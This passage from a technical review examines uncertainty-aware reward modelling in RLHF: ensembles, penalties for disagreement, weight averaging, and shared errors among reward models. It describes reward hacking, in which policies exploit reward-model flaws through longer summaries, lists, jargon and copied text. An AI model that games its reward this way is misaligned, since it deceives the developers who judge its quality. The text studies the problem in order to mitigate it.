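At α = 0, the score is the share of right answers that are confident minus the share of wrong answers that are confident. At α = 1, it is CT − CF. The researchers used α = 0.2. The first three rows below are examples from the paper's appendix, each with 110 pairs. The last row adds a model with no intervals, which is therefore always confident.

| Confident, right | Unsure, right | Confident, wrong | Unsure, wrong | Score at α = 0 | Score at α = 0.2 |
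|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 2 | 8 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 42 | 63 | 1 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 70 | 30 | 5 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.65 |

At α = 0, the model without intervals scores zero, which seems right for a model with no uncertainty estimate. At α = 0.2, it beats the other three. Its score depends heavily on accuracy, rising from 0.24 at 70% accuracy to 0.62 at 90%. The calibration limits wouldn't necessarily exclude it, since an ECE below 0.02 would put its EBCE below 0.01.

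The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the ensemble of small heads beat it after training on UltraFeedback. The choice and size of backbone mattered more than the method. Skywork backbones raised both accuracy and the confident-true rate. Larger models scored higher, with diminishing returns. The researchers attribute the diminishing returns to overconfidence, since the confident-false rate fell more slowly than the confident-true rate rose as models grew.

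Calibration varied less, with ECE typically below 0.10 and EBCE below 0.04, according to the appendix. However, on general-purpose Qwen3 models, the EBCE of the ensemble of heads rose sharply at 32 billion parameters. Small models mostly gave probabilities near 0.5 and were slightly overconfident when they didn't.

The advantage of a Skywork backbone is probably real, but the ranking score doesn't separate the effect of better uncertainty estimates from that of better predictions. The order of the methods is also somewhat arbitrary, because the intervals extended 2u either way for the heads and dropout but only 0.5u for the Bayesian head, and a wider interval turns confident predictions into unsure ones.

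### Tests of ranking from 2025 and 2026

In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. The models' scores for one correct answer about who created Superman varied widely. Some of that variation could arise because each model's scores have an arbitrary zero point.

*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring the variance of preference probabilities across an ensemble of five. The researchers compared the ensemble's choices with an oracle's on held-out prompts. Accuracy fell steadily from 92.0% in the tenth of pairs with the lowest variance to 59.4% in the tenth with the highest. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) was 0.670, so a randomly chosen error had a higher variance than a randomly chosen correct prediction 67% of the time, compared with 50%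 by chance.

This result may be no better than Gleave and Irving's, although it looks much better. With an overall error rate of 24.3%, an AUROC of 0.670 corresponds to a rank correlation of about 0.25, the same as for their three-member ensembles. The two correlations aren't strictly comparable, because the outcome here is only right or wrong, which caps the correlation at 0.74. A weak correlation can still be useful at the extremes, where a developer could discard the most doubtful tenth of pairs or have people check them.

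The variance of an ensemble's predicted probabilities tends to be largest when their average is near 0.5, where predictions are often wrong. A single model can also flag those pairs. To show that ensemble disagreement adds information, a test has to compare how well it predicts errors with how well the predicted probability's distance from 0.5 does, or compare pairs with the same average prediction.

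Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, used uncertainty to decide which pairs deserve a more expensive opinion. Their 8-billion-parameter model reads both responses together and predicts the lead of one over the other, so it has no arbitrary zero. A Gaussian-process layer estimates how far a pair is from the 6,766 training pairs. They sent the most uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and compared the resulting accuracy with that from sending the same number of pairs at random:

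| Benchmark | None sent | Share sent | Random pairs | Most uncertain pairs | All sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 87.3% | 9.2% | 87.5% | 89.2% | 92.3% |
| RewardBench | 87.3% | 42.5% | 89.1% | 91.6% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 68.0% | 10.7% | 70.0% | 71.6% | 88.1% |
| RM-Bench | 68.0% | 44.1% | 77.1% | 81.9% | 88.1% |

In the last row, choosing pairs by uncertainty captured 69% of the improvement from sending every pair, compared with 45% for choosing at random. DeepSeek-R1 also took longer to judge the uncertain pairs, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign that those pairs were harder.

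The advantage over random choice was 8.4 percentage points in code and 6.7 in mathematics, but only 3.1 in chat and 1.1 in safety. Code and mathematics were the reward model's weakest subjects, and DeepSeek-R1 did well in them. Simply recognizing code and mathematics would therefore have produced part of the gain. That ability is still useful for deciding when to consult a judge, but it is coarser than spotting individual errors within a subject.

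### Why fixed pairs are an easier test

*RewardUQ* left out reinforcement learning to study the uncertainty estimates without the variability that policy training adds. This makes the comparison cleaner but also easier, because nobody had selected the RewardBench responses for scoring highly on the reward models being tested.

Even on ordinary responses, a reward model's calibration depends on which language model wrote them. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) examined process reward models, which score each step of a solution by the chance that the solution will end in a correct answer. The reward models consistently overestimated that chance, and the overestimate tended to be larger when a weaker language model was writing the solution. Recalibration largely removed the bias, but the simpler methods did poorly on unfamiliar competition problems.

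Uncertainty estimates that are accurate across all responses can be much less reliable for the response selected by score. Suppose 100 responses are equally good, and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. An interval of ±1.96 around each score contains the true reward for 95% of the responses. But best-of-n with n = 100 returns the response with the largest positive error, which averages 2.5. The interval around that response's score misses the true reward 92% of the time.

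In that example, all the responses have the same estimated uncertainty, so penalizing uncertainty wouldn't change which one wins. A penalty can help only if the most overrated responses tend to have the highest estimated uncertainty. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that disagreement cannot detect an error shared by every member. On a fixed benchmark, such errors count as confident false predictions and may be rare, but training a policy on the ensemble's average score encourages more of them.

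## Does penalizing uncertain rewards stop a language model from exploiting them?

A policy trained on a single reward model can raise its reward by producing whatever that model overrates. With an ensemble, a developer can discourage such responses by lowering the reward wherever the members disagree. In most published experiments this reduces overoptimization, and in some it prevents it. But much of the benefit comes from simply combining several models, and the penalty also lowers the reward for good responses that are unlike the training data.

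### Mean, minimum and variance penalty

Coste and colleagues compared three rules for turning the scores of k members into one reward:

mean: r̄

minimum: min rᵢ

variance penalty: r̄ − λu²

As before, r̄ and u are the mean and standard deviation of the members' scores, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Coste and colleagues call the minimum rule worst-case optimization and the variance penalty uncertainty-weighted optimization. Both require the members' scores to have a common zero, but the mean does not, because adding a constant to one member's scores shifts the mean score of every response to a prompt by the same amount.

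Suppose eight of ten ensemble members give a response a score of 2 and the other two give it −2. The mean is 1.2. Eight scores lie 0.8 above the mean and two lie 3.2 below it, so the variance is 2.56. Another response gets 1 from every member.

| Rule | Disputed response | Rival | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.2 | 1 | Disputed |
| Minimum | −2 | 1 | Rival |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | −0.08 | 1 | Rival |

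Averaging the ensemble's scores reduces the effect of one member's error but does not remove it. If one member in ten overrates a response by 10 points, the mean rises by one point. The minimum exceeds the true reward only if every member overrates the response. It has no setting to tune, but it discards all the scores except one, and it falls further below the mean as the ensemble grows. If the scores are normally distributed, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of ten is 1.54 below.

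The variance penalty treats unusually high scores the same as unusually low ones. If all ten members score a response at 2, its reward is 2. If one member's score then rises to 6, the mean rises to 2.4 but the variance rises to 1.44, so with λ = 0.5 the reward falls to 1.68.

### One formula behind the three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived a single formula that contains all three rules. They treat the reward of a response as a random quantity with distribution p. In the example, p gives each of the ten scores a probability of 0.1. An imaginary adversary may replace p with a gloomier distribution Q, but pays for the change in proportion to its KL divergence from p. The cautious reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

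r̃ = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q‖p) }

The adversary's best choice is to multiply each probability by e^(−r/β) and rescale:

Q(r) = p(r) · e^(−r/β) / C, with C = E_p[e^(−r/β)]

It follows that log(Q/p) = −r/β − log C, so the adversary's cost is −E_Q[r] − β log C. The first term cancels the expected reward, which leaves

r̃ = −β log E_p[e^(−r/β)]

With β = 1, the adversary raises the weight of the two low scores from 20% to 93%, which lowers the expected reward from 1.2 to −1.73. Adding the adversary's penalty of 1.27 for changing the weights gives a cautious reward of −0.46.

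When β is very large, any change to p costs too much and the formula gives the mean. When β is close to zero, the lowest score dominates the average inside the logarithm and the formula gives the minimum. If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then E[e^(−r/β)] = e^(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), and

r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β)

This is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). The ten scores in the example are far from normally distributed, so the exact formula and the Gaussian version differ:

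| β | Exact formula | Gaussian version |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.5 | −1.20 | −1.36 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −3.92 |
| 0.1 | −1.84 | −11.6 |

At β = 0.25, the Gaussian version assigns −3.92 to a response that no member scored below −2, whereas the exact formula can never go below the lowest member's score. At β = 1, the Gaussian version gives too high a score because it doesn't account for the outlying scores all being low.

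Hahami and colleagues still recommend the Gaussian version as the default for small ensembles, because even a variance estimated from five scores has a relative error of about 71%, and finer features of the distribution are harder to estimate. Their recommendation seems reasonable when β is large compared with the spread. When β is small, a developer would at least want to keep the reward from falling below the lowest member's score.

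Hahami and colleagues also suggest setting β equal to the strength of the KL penalty in reinforcement learning, so that nobody has to tune λ, though they acknowledge that the two constants play different roles and need not be equal. Their paper reports no experiments, and the suggestion doesn't fit Coste and colleagues' settings well. For a KL penalty of 0.01, the formula gives λ = 50, but Coste and colleagues used λ = 0.5.

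The same framework has an optimistic version, β log E_p[e^(r/β)], which gives 1.78 in the example at β = 1. It follows from averaging the factor e^(r/β) in the optimal policy over the possible rewards, without an adversary. So probability theory alone doesn't favor caution. The argument for caution is that optimization selects for errors, which makes the highest-scoring responses worse than their scores indicate.

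### The 2023 experiments

Coste and colleagues were the first to test these rules against overoptimization in language models, and their study remains the standard reference. They used the gold-model setup with open models: a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy, reward models with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. The policy generated two responses to each of 46,000 prompts, and the gold model labeled the pairs. They ran the experiments both with these clean labels and with 25% of them wrong. Each ensemble had five members, which shared a pretrained model and all the training data and differed only in the random initialization of the head and the order of the data.

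The best-of-n experiments went up to n = 12,500 on 1,000 prompts and took about 700 GPU-hours. With the 44-million-parameter reward models, all three rules (mean, minimum and variance penalty) improved the final gold score over the average single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the gold score eventually declined under the mean rule but not under the other two.

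Percentages of a score with an arbitrary zero are hard to interpret, and the win rates are more modest. With noisy labels, the gold model preferred the ensemble's final choice to a single model's on 57.8% of prompts for the mean, 58.3% for the minimum and 58.2% for the variance penalty. Nearly all of the gain in that setting came from having five models and very little from the caution. The penalty made more difference in reinforcement learning, as the win rates with noisy labels show for the smallest and largest reward models:

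| Reward-model size | Optimization | Mean | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | Best-of-n | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| 7 million | Reinforcement learning | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | Best-of-n | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| 1.3 billion | Reinforcement learning | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In reinforcement learning, win rates varied by 3 to 4 points depending on which single model the ensemble was compared with, so the penalty's advantage was about twice that variation.

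In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, both cautious rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it without visibly reducing performance, and the result held when training ran for 10,000 steps instead of 3,000. With a single reward model, eliminating overoptimization required a KL penalty of 0.2, twenty times as strong, which considerably lowered the final gold score.

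With noisy labels, the variance between the ensemble members' scores grew about 2.5-fold when a policy was trained on their mean, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. This is some direct evidence that the penalty keeps the policy from drifting toward responses on which the members disagree, as it did when trained on the mean alone.

An ensemble also reduces the risk of relying on a bad reward model, because a developer can't easily tell which single model is safe. In these experiments, the member with the highest validation loss did not lead to overoptimization in best-of-n, while some with lower losses did. Ensembles of four or five members performed about equally well, and ensembles of three performed noticeably worse. Most reasonable values of λ worked.

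The sample answers show that "eliminating overoptimization" doesn't guarantee accuracy. When asked for the closest airport to Seattle, the policy trained on a single reward model kept repeating that the airport was a major hub. The policy trained with the variance penalty avoided most of the repetition, but it placed the Seattle-Tacoma airport 70 miles east of the city, when it is roughly a dozen miles south. The penalty can remove responses that exploit one ensemble member's quirks, but it doesn't supply knowledge that all the members lack.

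The flipped labels probably made the task easier than it would be with real people. Because the flips are random, what each member learns from them depends partly on chance, and the members end up disagreeing. But every member can learn a consistent human tendency, such as preferring longer answers. Eisenstein and colleagues, who used human preference data, got less favorable results for a similar reason.

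### Averaging weights instead of scores

If averaging brings much of the benefit, a developer might want the average without the cost of running every member. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, fine-tuned several reward models from one pretrained model and then averaged their weights:

φ = (1/M) Σ φᵢ

Averaging the members' weights produces a single network, which takes no more memory or computation to run than one member. This works because models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights stay close enough together. It normally fails for unrelated networks, because the same unit can do different jobs in each. Ramé and colleagues tested the method by taking weighted averages of two reward models' weights. Each averaged model was at least as accurate as the same weighted average of the two models' accuracies. To make the members differ, they varied the order of the data, the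 learning rate, the dropout rate and the checkpoint at which fine-tuning on preferences began.

When the members' weights differ only slightly, the weight-averaged model gives roughly the average of their scores. Ramé and colleagues argue that it also relies less on features that only some members learned. In their simplified linear model, each run learns a given feature with probability p. Averaging scores gives the feature a weight of p. Averaging weights multiplies its weight by p twice, once in the part of the network that extracts the feature and once in the head that uses it, which gives p². A feature that one run in five learns therefore gets a weight of 0.2 in an ordinary ensemble and 0.04 in the averaged model, while a feature that every run learns keeps its full weight in both.

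They tested this on summaries, using small models from Google's PaLM family and labels from a larger PaLM model. When they flipped 25% of the training labels, the averaged model fitted the wrong labels less closely than an ordinary ensemble did, and it was more accurate on 92,000 comparisons of unfamiliar summaries, though by at most about one percentage point. The effect on reinforcement learning was much larger. A policy trained on six averaged reward models beat one trained on the best single model in 79.4% of comparisons judged by the larger PaLM model. Averaging delayed the decline in quality but did not prevent it, and going from six models to ten delayed it further without raising peak quality.

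The ordinary ensemble in the reinforcement-learning tests had only two members because of the compute required, so these results don't show that averaging weights beats a good ensemble. However, the averaged model did better than that ensemble even when it also combined only two models.

A developer who keeps only the averaged model φ has one score per response, so they cannot measure disagreement between members and use it to penalize rewards, flag doubtful responses or choose comparisons. The members must also start from the same pretrained model, which rules out the more varied ensembles that separate pretraining allows. Ramé and colleagues point out that if every member relies on summary length, the averaged model is likely to do so too.

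### Caution inside policy training

Several later methods change the training of the policy or the reward model instead of subtracting a penalty from each score. (AdvPO, described earlier, is one of these.) Banerjee and colleagues make the KL penalty stronger where the reward is less certain. For each response, the policy maximizes

r̂(x, y) − σ²(x, y) · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where r̂ is the estimated reward, σ² its variance and π₀ the reference policy. The policy can move a long way toward responses with reliable scores but has to stay near the reference for the others. With β as an overall strength for the penalty, the best policy is

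π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp[(r̂ − c)/(βσ²) − 1]

where c is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to one. (Banerjee and colleagues give a simpler solution without c, but the arbitrary zero of the scores would then affect the policy.) As σ² grows, the exponent approaches −1, and the response ends up with about 37% of its reference probability whatever its score.

Simulations compared an ordinary policy with a variance-aware one on three possible responses, the worst of which had by far the least certain score. The ordinary policy did worse than choosing at random in 39% of simulations, because noise often made the worst response look best. The variance-aware policy did so in 0.15%. Under comparable limits on how far each policy can move, the variance-aware policy is also provably no more likely than the ordinary one to end up below the reference. The proof assumes that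 errors on different responses are independent and average zero, which would not hold for a mistake such as overrating every long answer.

The main experiment compared 80 GPT-2 policies trained with each method. Ten 2-billion-parameter reward models provided the reward, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model provided the true score. Results became more consistent, with the share of policies that ended up below the reference falling from 29% to 5%, but the average true reward hardly changed (0.31 and 0.34, within the noise).

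Six further tests used Mistral and Qwen policies with up to 7 billion parameters. A language-model judge gave each response an interval, such as 40 to 60, and the reward was a random number from that interval. The share of policies that fell below the reference was again smaller, by 5 to 29 percentage points in most cases. But the true reward in these tests was the midpoint of the judge's own interval, so the policy had no systematic error to exploit. The comparison is also confounded by the strength of the KL penalty. An interval 20 points wide has a variance of 33, which makes the penalty 33 times as strong as the ordinary policy's. The experiments did not test a uniformly stronger KL penalty, which might have produced some of the same consistency.

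Pan and colleagues apply a similar idea to algorithms that compare each response with the others in its group. These algorithms usually divide the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. In the paper's example, four responses to a request for a brief tip include a good one with a score of 8 and a rambling one with a score of 20. The group's mean is 9, so the good response gets an advantage of −0.15 and the rambling one gets +1.66. Pan and colleagues multiply each advantage by

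s² / (s² + nᵢ²)

where nᵢ² is the estimated noise variance of that response's score and s² is the variance between responses that remains after subtracting the average noise. They also divide by s instead of the full standard deviation. The rambling response has a very uncertain score, so its advantage shrinks to nearly zero. The good response has a reliable score, but the formula still compares it with the unweighted mean of 9, so its advantage remains negative and training still makes it less likely. Pan and colleagues tested their reward model's predictions and left the effect on policies to future work.

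*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) builds the caution into a single reward model instead of using an ensemble. Its method, PET, starts from a trained reward model. It repeatedly samples 64 responses to a prompt, finds the one that the current reward model scores highest, and lowers that score relative to the score of a reference response. The objective also keeps the usual loss on human comparisons. Lowering a high score that the comparisons support raises this loss, so such scores tend to stay high, while scores with no support in the data can fall without raising it.

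They trained 1-billion-parameter Pythia policies to summarize Reddit posts and measured how often a larger language model preferred the results to human summaries. The KL divergence from the reference policy is in parentheses:

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9) | 7.2% (193) |
| PET | 36.0% (12) | 40.8% (114) |

Without a KL penalty, the ordinary reward model led to a collapse, which PET prevented. But PET's best result was only 0.6 points above that of the ordinary model with a KL penalty, which is far simpler to use. The more interesting finding is that a policy with a KL divergence of 114 can still be good, even though a KL penalty strong enough to protect an ordinary reward model from exploitation would exclude it.

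Some methods that train a policy directly on comparisons also use the minimum rule. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) trains several such policies, each of which implies a reward for every response. It shifts these rewards to a common zero for each prompt, takes the lowest for each response, and derives the final policy from the result without a separate reinforcement-learning run.

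### The price of caution

Caution prevents overestimates by accepting underestimates. Suppose the true reward r\*(y) always lies within u(y) of the score r(y), and the system returns the response with the highest lower bound, r − u. Call that response ŷ and the truly best one y\*. Then

r\*(ŷ) ≥ r(ŷ) − u(ŷ) ≥ r(y\*) − u(y\*) ≥ r\*(y\*) − 2u(y\*)

The loss is at most 2u(y\*), a bound that depends only on the uncertainty about the best response. Picking the response with the highest score, ŷ, can lose as much as u(ŷ) + u(y\*), and optimization tends to find a ŷ with high uncertainty. Penalizing uncertainty therefore works well when the best response resembles the training data.

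Penalizing uncertainty works badly when the best response is unusual. Suppose a conventional answer has a true reward of 1 and an uncertainty of 0.1, while an original one has a true reward of 2 and an uncertainty of 1.5. Even if the reward model scores both correctly, subtracting the uncertainty gives lower bounds of 0.9 and 0.5, so the system returns the conventional answer. A policy trained on these penalized rewards would gradually stop producing the original one.

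*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) describes this trade-off for reinforcement learning in general. It also shows that keeping a policy close to its data is a special case of penalizing uncertainty, in which the penalty ignores how informative the data are about each choice. Strengthening this cruder penalty may not make a policy safer. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, the policies that initial training had kept closest to their reference were damaged most by later training on the mean of three reward models, though the study compared only three penalty strengths.

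Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured both the benefit and the cost in best-of-n with a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy. Their penalty comes from a small network that learns to predict the reward model's internal features on the policy's ordinary responses to school mathematics problems. Where its prediction is poor, the response is probably unusual, and they subtract a multiple of the squared error from the score. They sampled up to 512 responses per question and counted correct answers on the same kind of problems (GSM8K), on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and on a set of varied reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). Each cell gives the accuracy at the best n, then at n = 512:

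| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty added almost 10 points on GSM8K at n = 512, but only about 3 points compared with the plain reward at its best n. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model and returning the most typical response worked best. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the reward model failing on problems much harder than those it was trained on.

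Some of the gain may also come from formatting, since the prompts asked for the final answer in a set form and typical responses follow it. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000 even though it lacked the required ending, and the penalty moved it to 996th. Choosing the most typical response works when the policy usually gets a question right, but when the policy usually gets it wrong, a correct answer may be unusual and the penalty would lower its score.

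## Why do reward models fine-tuned from one pretrained model make the same mistakes?

Penalizing disagreement among ensemble members doesn't lower the score of a response that they all overrate equally. Reward models fine-tuned from one pretrained model often share such errors. Pretraining each model separately makes shared errors less common but doesn't eliminate them. Most of the direct evidence comes from a study by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023, final version 2024), whose reward models had at most 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Later work has mostly varied other things, such as the base model or the preference data.

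### Equal accuracy, different rewards

Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models with every combination of five pretraining seeds and five fine-tuning seeds on three tasks. Two tasks used human comparisons. In TL;DR, the policy summarizes Reddit posts, and in Helpfulness, it answers as an assistant. In the third task, XSum/NLI, the policy summarizes news articles, and the reward model rates whether the article supports the summary.

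The 25 reward models for each task and size were almost equally accurate on familiar data. At 3 billion parameters, accuracy averaged 71.4% on TL;DR, 69.2% on Helpfulness and 91.3% on XSum/NLI, with standard deviations of 0.5 to 0.8 points. But the models diverged on responses selected for their high scores. Researchers call this underspecification, meaning that the training data and procedure determine how a model behaves on familiar inputs but not on unfamiliar ones.

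To measure the divergence, the team let one reward model pick the best of n responses, then had the other models score its choice. These are the average scores at 3 billion parameters:

| Model giving the score | TL;DR, n = 1 | TL;DR, n = 64 | Helpfulness, n = 1 | Helpfulness, n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model that chose the response | 0.67 | 2.88 | 0.59 | 2.29 |
| Same pretraining, different fine-tuning seed | 0.67 | 2.63 | 0.59 | 2.10 |
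| Different pretraining seed | 0.67 | 2.35 | 0.59 | 1.96 |

On TL;DR, selecting outputs by one reward model's score raised that score by 2.21 points. Scores from models with the same pretraining rose 89% as much, and scores from models with different pretraining rose 76% as much. The difference is due to overrating shared by models from the same pretraining run. The 76% may also include errors, since all the models were trained on the same comparisons.

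Reward models with the same pretraining also agree more often on which summary is best. Given the same 64 summaries, two such models ranked the same one first 43% of the time, compared with 26% for models with different pretraining and under 2% by chance. Reinforcement learning increased disagreement between the models, especially with a weak KL penalty.

### How much separate pretraining helped

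Eisenstein and colleagues then compared ensembles of five reward models, using a larger T5 reward model as the judge. Each ensemble averaged its members' scores. The table gives the share of prompts on which the judge preferred the best-of-n response to one from the original policy, with n = 64 on TL;DR and n = 32 on Helpfulness.

| Task and reward-model size | Single model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
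|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| TL;DR, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| TL;DR, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Helpfulness, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Helpfulness, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Helpfulness, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

At the largest size on TL;DR, the pretrain ensemble's win rate was 4.7 points higher than a single model's, and separate pretraining contributed 2.7 of those points. The gain is modest, but the share of prompts without a win fell by about a third, from 14.7% to 10%. Using a bigger model helped about as much as ensembling. Five separately pretrained 770-million-parameter models, with 3.85 billion parameters in all, had almost the same TL;DR win rate as one 3-billion-parameter model and did slightly better on Helpfulness.

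The judge was trained on the same preference data as the models it was judging, so it may have shared their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also prompted PaLM 2, a general-purpose language model not trained on those data, to act as a judge. Its judgments confirmed the advantage of pretrain ensembles on TL;DR in best-of-n but showed no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble on Helpfulness.

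For reinforcement learning, the team trained a separate policy at each of several KL penalty strengths. With a weak enough penalty, the T5 judge's scores sometimes fell even as the training reward rose. This happened most often with single reward models and least often with pretrain ensembles, where it occurred only at the smallest size. PaLM 2's evaluations showed more overoptimization than the T5 judge's did. This suggests that even a judge larger than the reward models can miss a decline in quality if it was trained on the same comparisons.

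### The exploits that survived

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for specific changes in the policy's responses. They trained policies on the mean score of a pretrain ensemble and on each of its members separately, using reward models with 770 million parameters.

In the human preference data for Helpfulness, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were lists. After reinforcement learning, lists made up roughly 50% of the responses from policies trained against the ensemble and against three of its five members. The other two members apparently encouraged lists less, but averaging the five members' scores did not prevent the increase.

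The reward models may have inherited a bias toward lists from pretraining, or lists may tend to occur with something else that people preferred, such as covering more points. A simple preference for lists in the labels doesn't explain why the models favor them. If lists are equally common among preferred and rejected responses, people must have chosen the list in about half of the pairs with only one list.

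On TL;DR, the ensemble's policy wrote summaries twice as long as before, and the longest passage copied from the post also doubled. People had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, but the policy went far beyond anything in the preference data.

On XSum/NLI, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. Summaries with fewer claims have fewer opportunities for error, so the reward models may have correctly scored these as factually consistent. But the reward did not measure whether a summary was informative, a problem that more accurate reward models would share. The ensembles brought only small gains on this task.

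Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimization moves responses into regions far from the training data, where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction. That describes the failure but doesn't explain why the members extrapolate alike. There are at least four possible causes, and separating them requires different comparisons:

| Possible cause | What to change | What to keep fixed |
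|---|---|---|
| Features inherited from pretraining | The pretrained model | Architecture, preference data, fine-tuning method |
| Small weight changes during fine-tuning | How far the weights move | Pretrained model, preference data |
| Biases in the preference data | The preference data | Pretrained model, fine-tuning method |
| Architecture and size | The architecture or size | Pretraining text, preference data |

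### Features inherited from pretraining

Changing only the pretraining seed is the cleanest test of inherited features, and the cross-scoring results show that the seed matters. However, all five T5 models learned from the same web text, so they may have acquired many of the same features despite their different seeds.

Other researchers have compared reward models built on different base models. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as the answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love". Another model, trained by the same developer on the same preference data but built on Meta's Llama, favored "Freedom".

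In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical preference data and settings. The Llama models ranked words about individual achievement higher, and the Gemma models ranked words about relationships higher. Before any preference training, Llama and Gemma showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the reward models narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and in a further test with Qwen models, a gap remained even after 100,000.

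An ensemble of different base models could reveal these biases as disagreement, while an ensemble built on Llama alone would hide them. However, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* tested mainly one-word answers and doesn't show how often optimized long responses exploit such biases. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) provides broader but less specific evidence. It found that reward-model performance varied significantly when only the base model changed.

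Some inherited biases may be common to all base models. In the 2025 study, more frequent English words tended to get higher rewards. This held for at least seven of the ten models on each question, including the question that asked for the worst thing ever. Christian and colleagues suspect that the models' training in predicting common words affects their rewards. An ensemble that mixes Llama and Gemma reward models would not remove a bias that both have.

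### Small weight changes during fine-tuning

Two models pretrained with different seeds differ in their features and their starting weights. If fine-tuning moves the weights only a little, models from one pretraining run will stay close to each other even when the preference data would allow very different solutions. The seed comparison can't separate this effect from that of inherited features. The controlled experiment with Llama and Gemma can't either, since it used LoRA adapters, which restricted how the weights could change.

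*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) studied language models other than reward models and found that fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model tend to fall into a small set of basins. Within a basin, one can move in a straight line from one model's weights to another's without a large rise in the loss. Models in the same basin also tended to generalize in similar ways to unfamiliar data. According to *Task Vector Descent* (2026), ordinary training runs that split from one checkpoint after an early shared phase also end up connected by such a low-loss line, even if they see the data in different orders. Ramé and colleagues' method of averaging reward models' weights depends on this connectivity.

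Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how much diversity a shared start removes. They trained small models to predict text one byte at a time and split the runs at different points. They defined the spread as the improvement in loss from pooling the members' predictions, compared with the average member. When members shared a fraction s of their training, the fraction of the spread lost was about

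0.857 · s^0.445

Sharing half of training removed about 63% of the spread. Pairs of LoRA adapters trained from a late checkpoint had a quarter to half as much spread as full copies trained from the same checkpoint. Even pairs of very large adapters had less than half the spread of the full copies.

The formula doesn't apply directly to reward models. It predicts that 14% of the spread remains when members share all their training, although the members would then be identical and have no spread. The models it describes also continued with the same task after the split, whereas a reward model starts a new task with a new head.

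A direct test would fine-tune several reward models from one pretrained model, vary the learning rate or the number of layers reset to random values, and check whether their errors on optimized responses diverge. By contrast, Banerjee and colleagues trained their ten reward models as ten heads on one frozen Gemma model, so the backbone's weights did not change.

### The same preference data

An experiment has to change the data and keep the pretrained model to show that shared errors come from the data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) came close to this. It studied four reward models based on different versions of Llama and Gemma, all trained on the Skywork preference collection. GPT-4o rewrote responses to exaggerate one feature at a time, and people judged the resulting pairs.

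On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs, and on more than half of the pairs that tested vague language or jargon. Part of this disagreement could come from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork comparisons, when only one response used a list or similar structure, labelers chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. That preference for jargon is small, but in the controlled test the reward models favored jargon much more strongly than people did.

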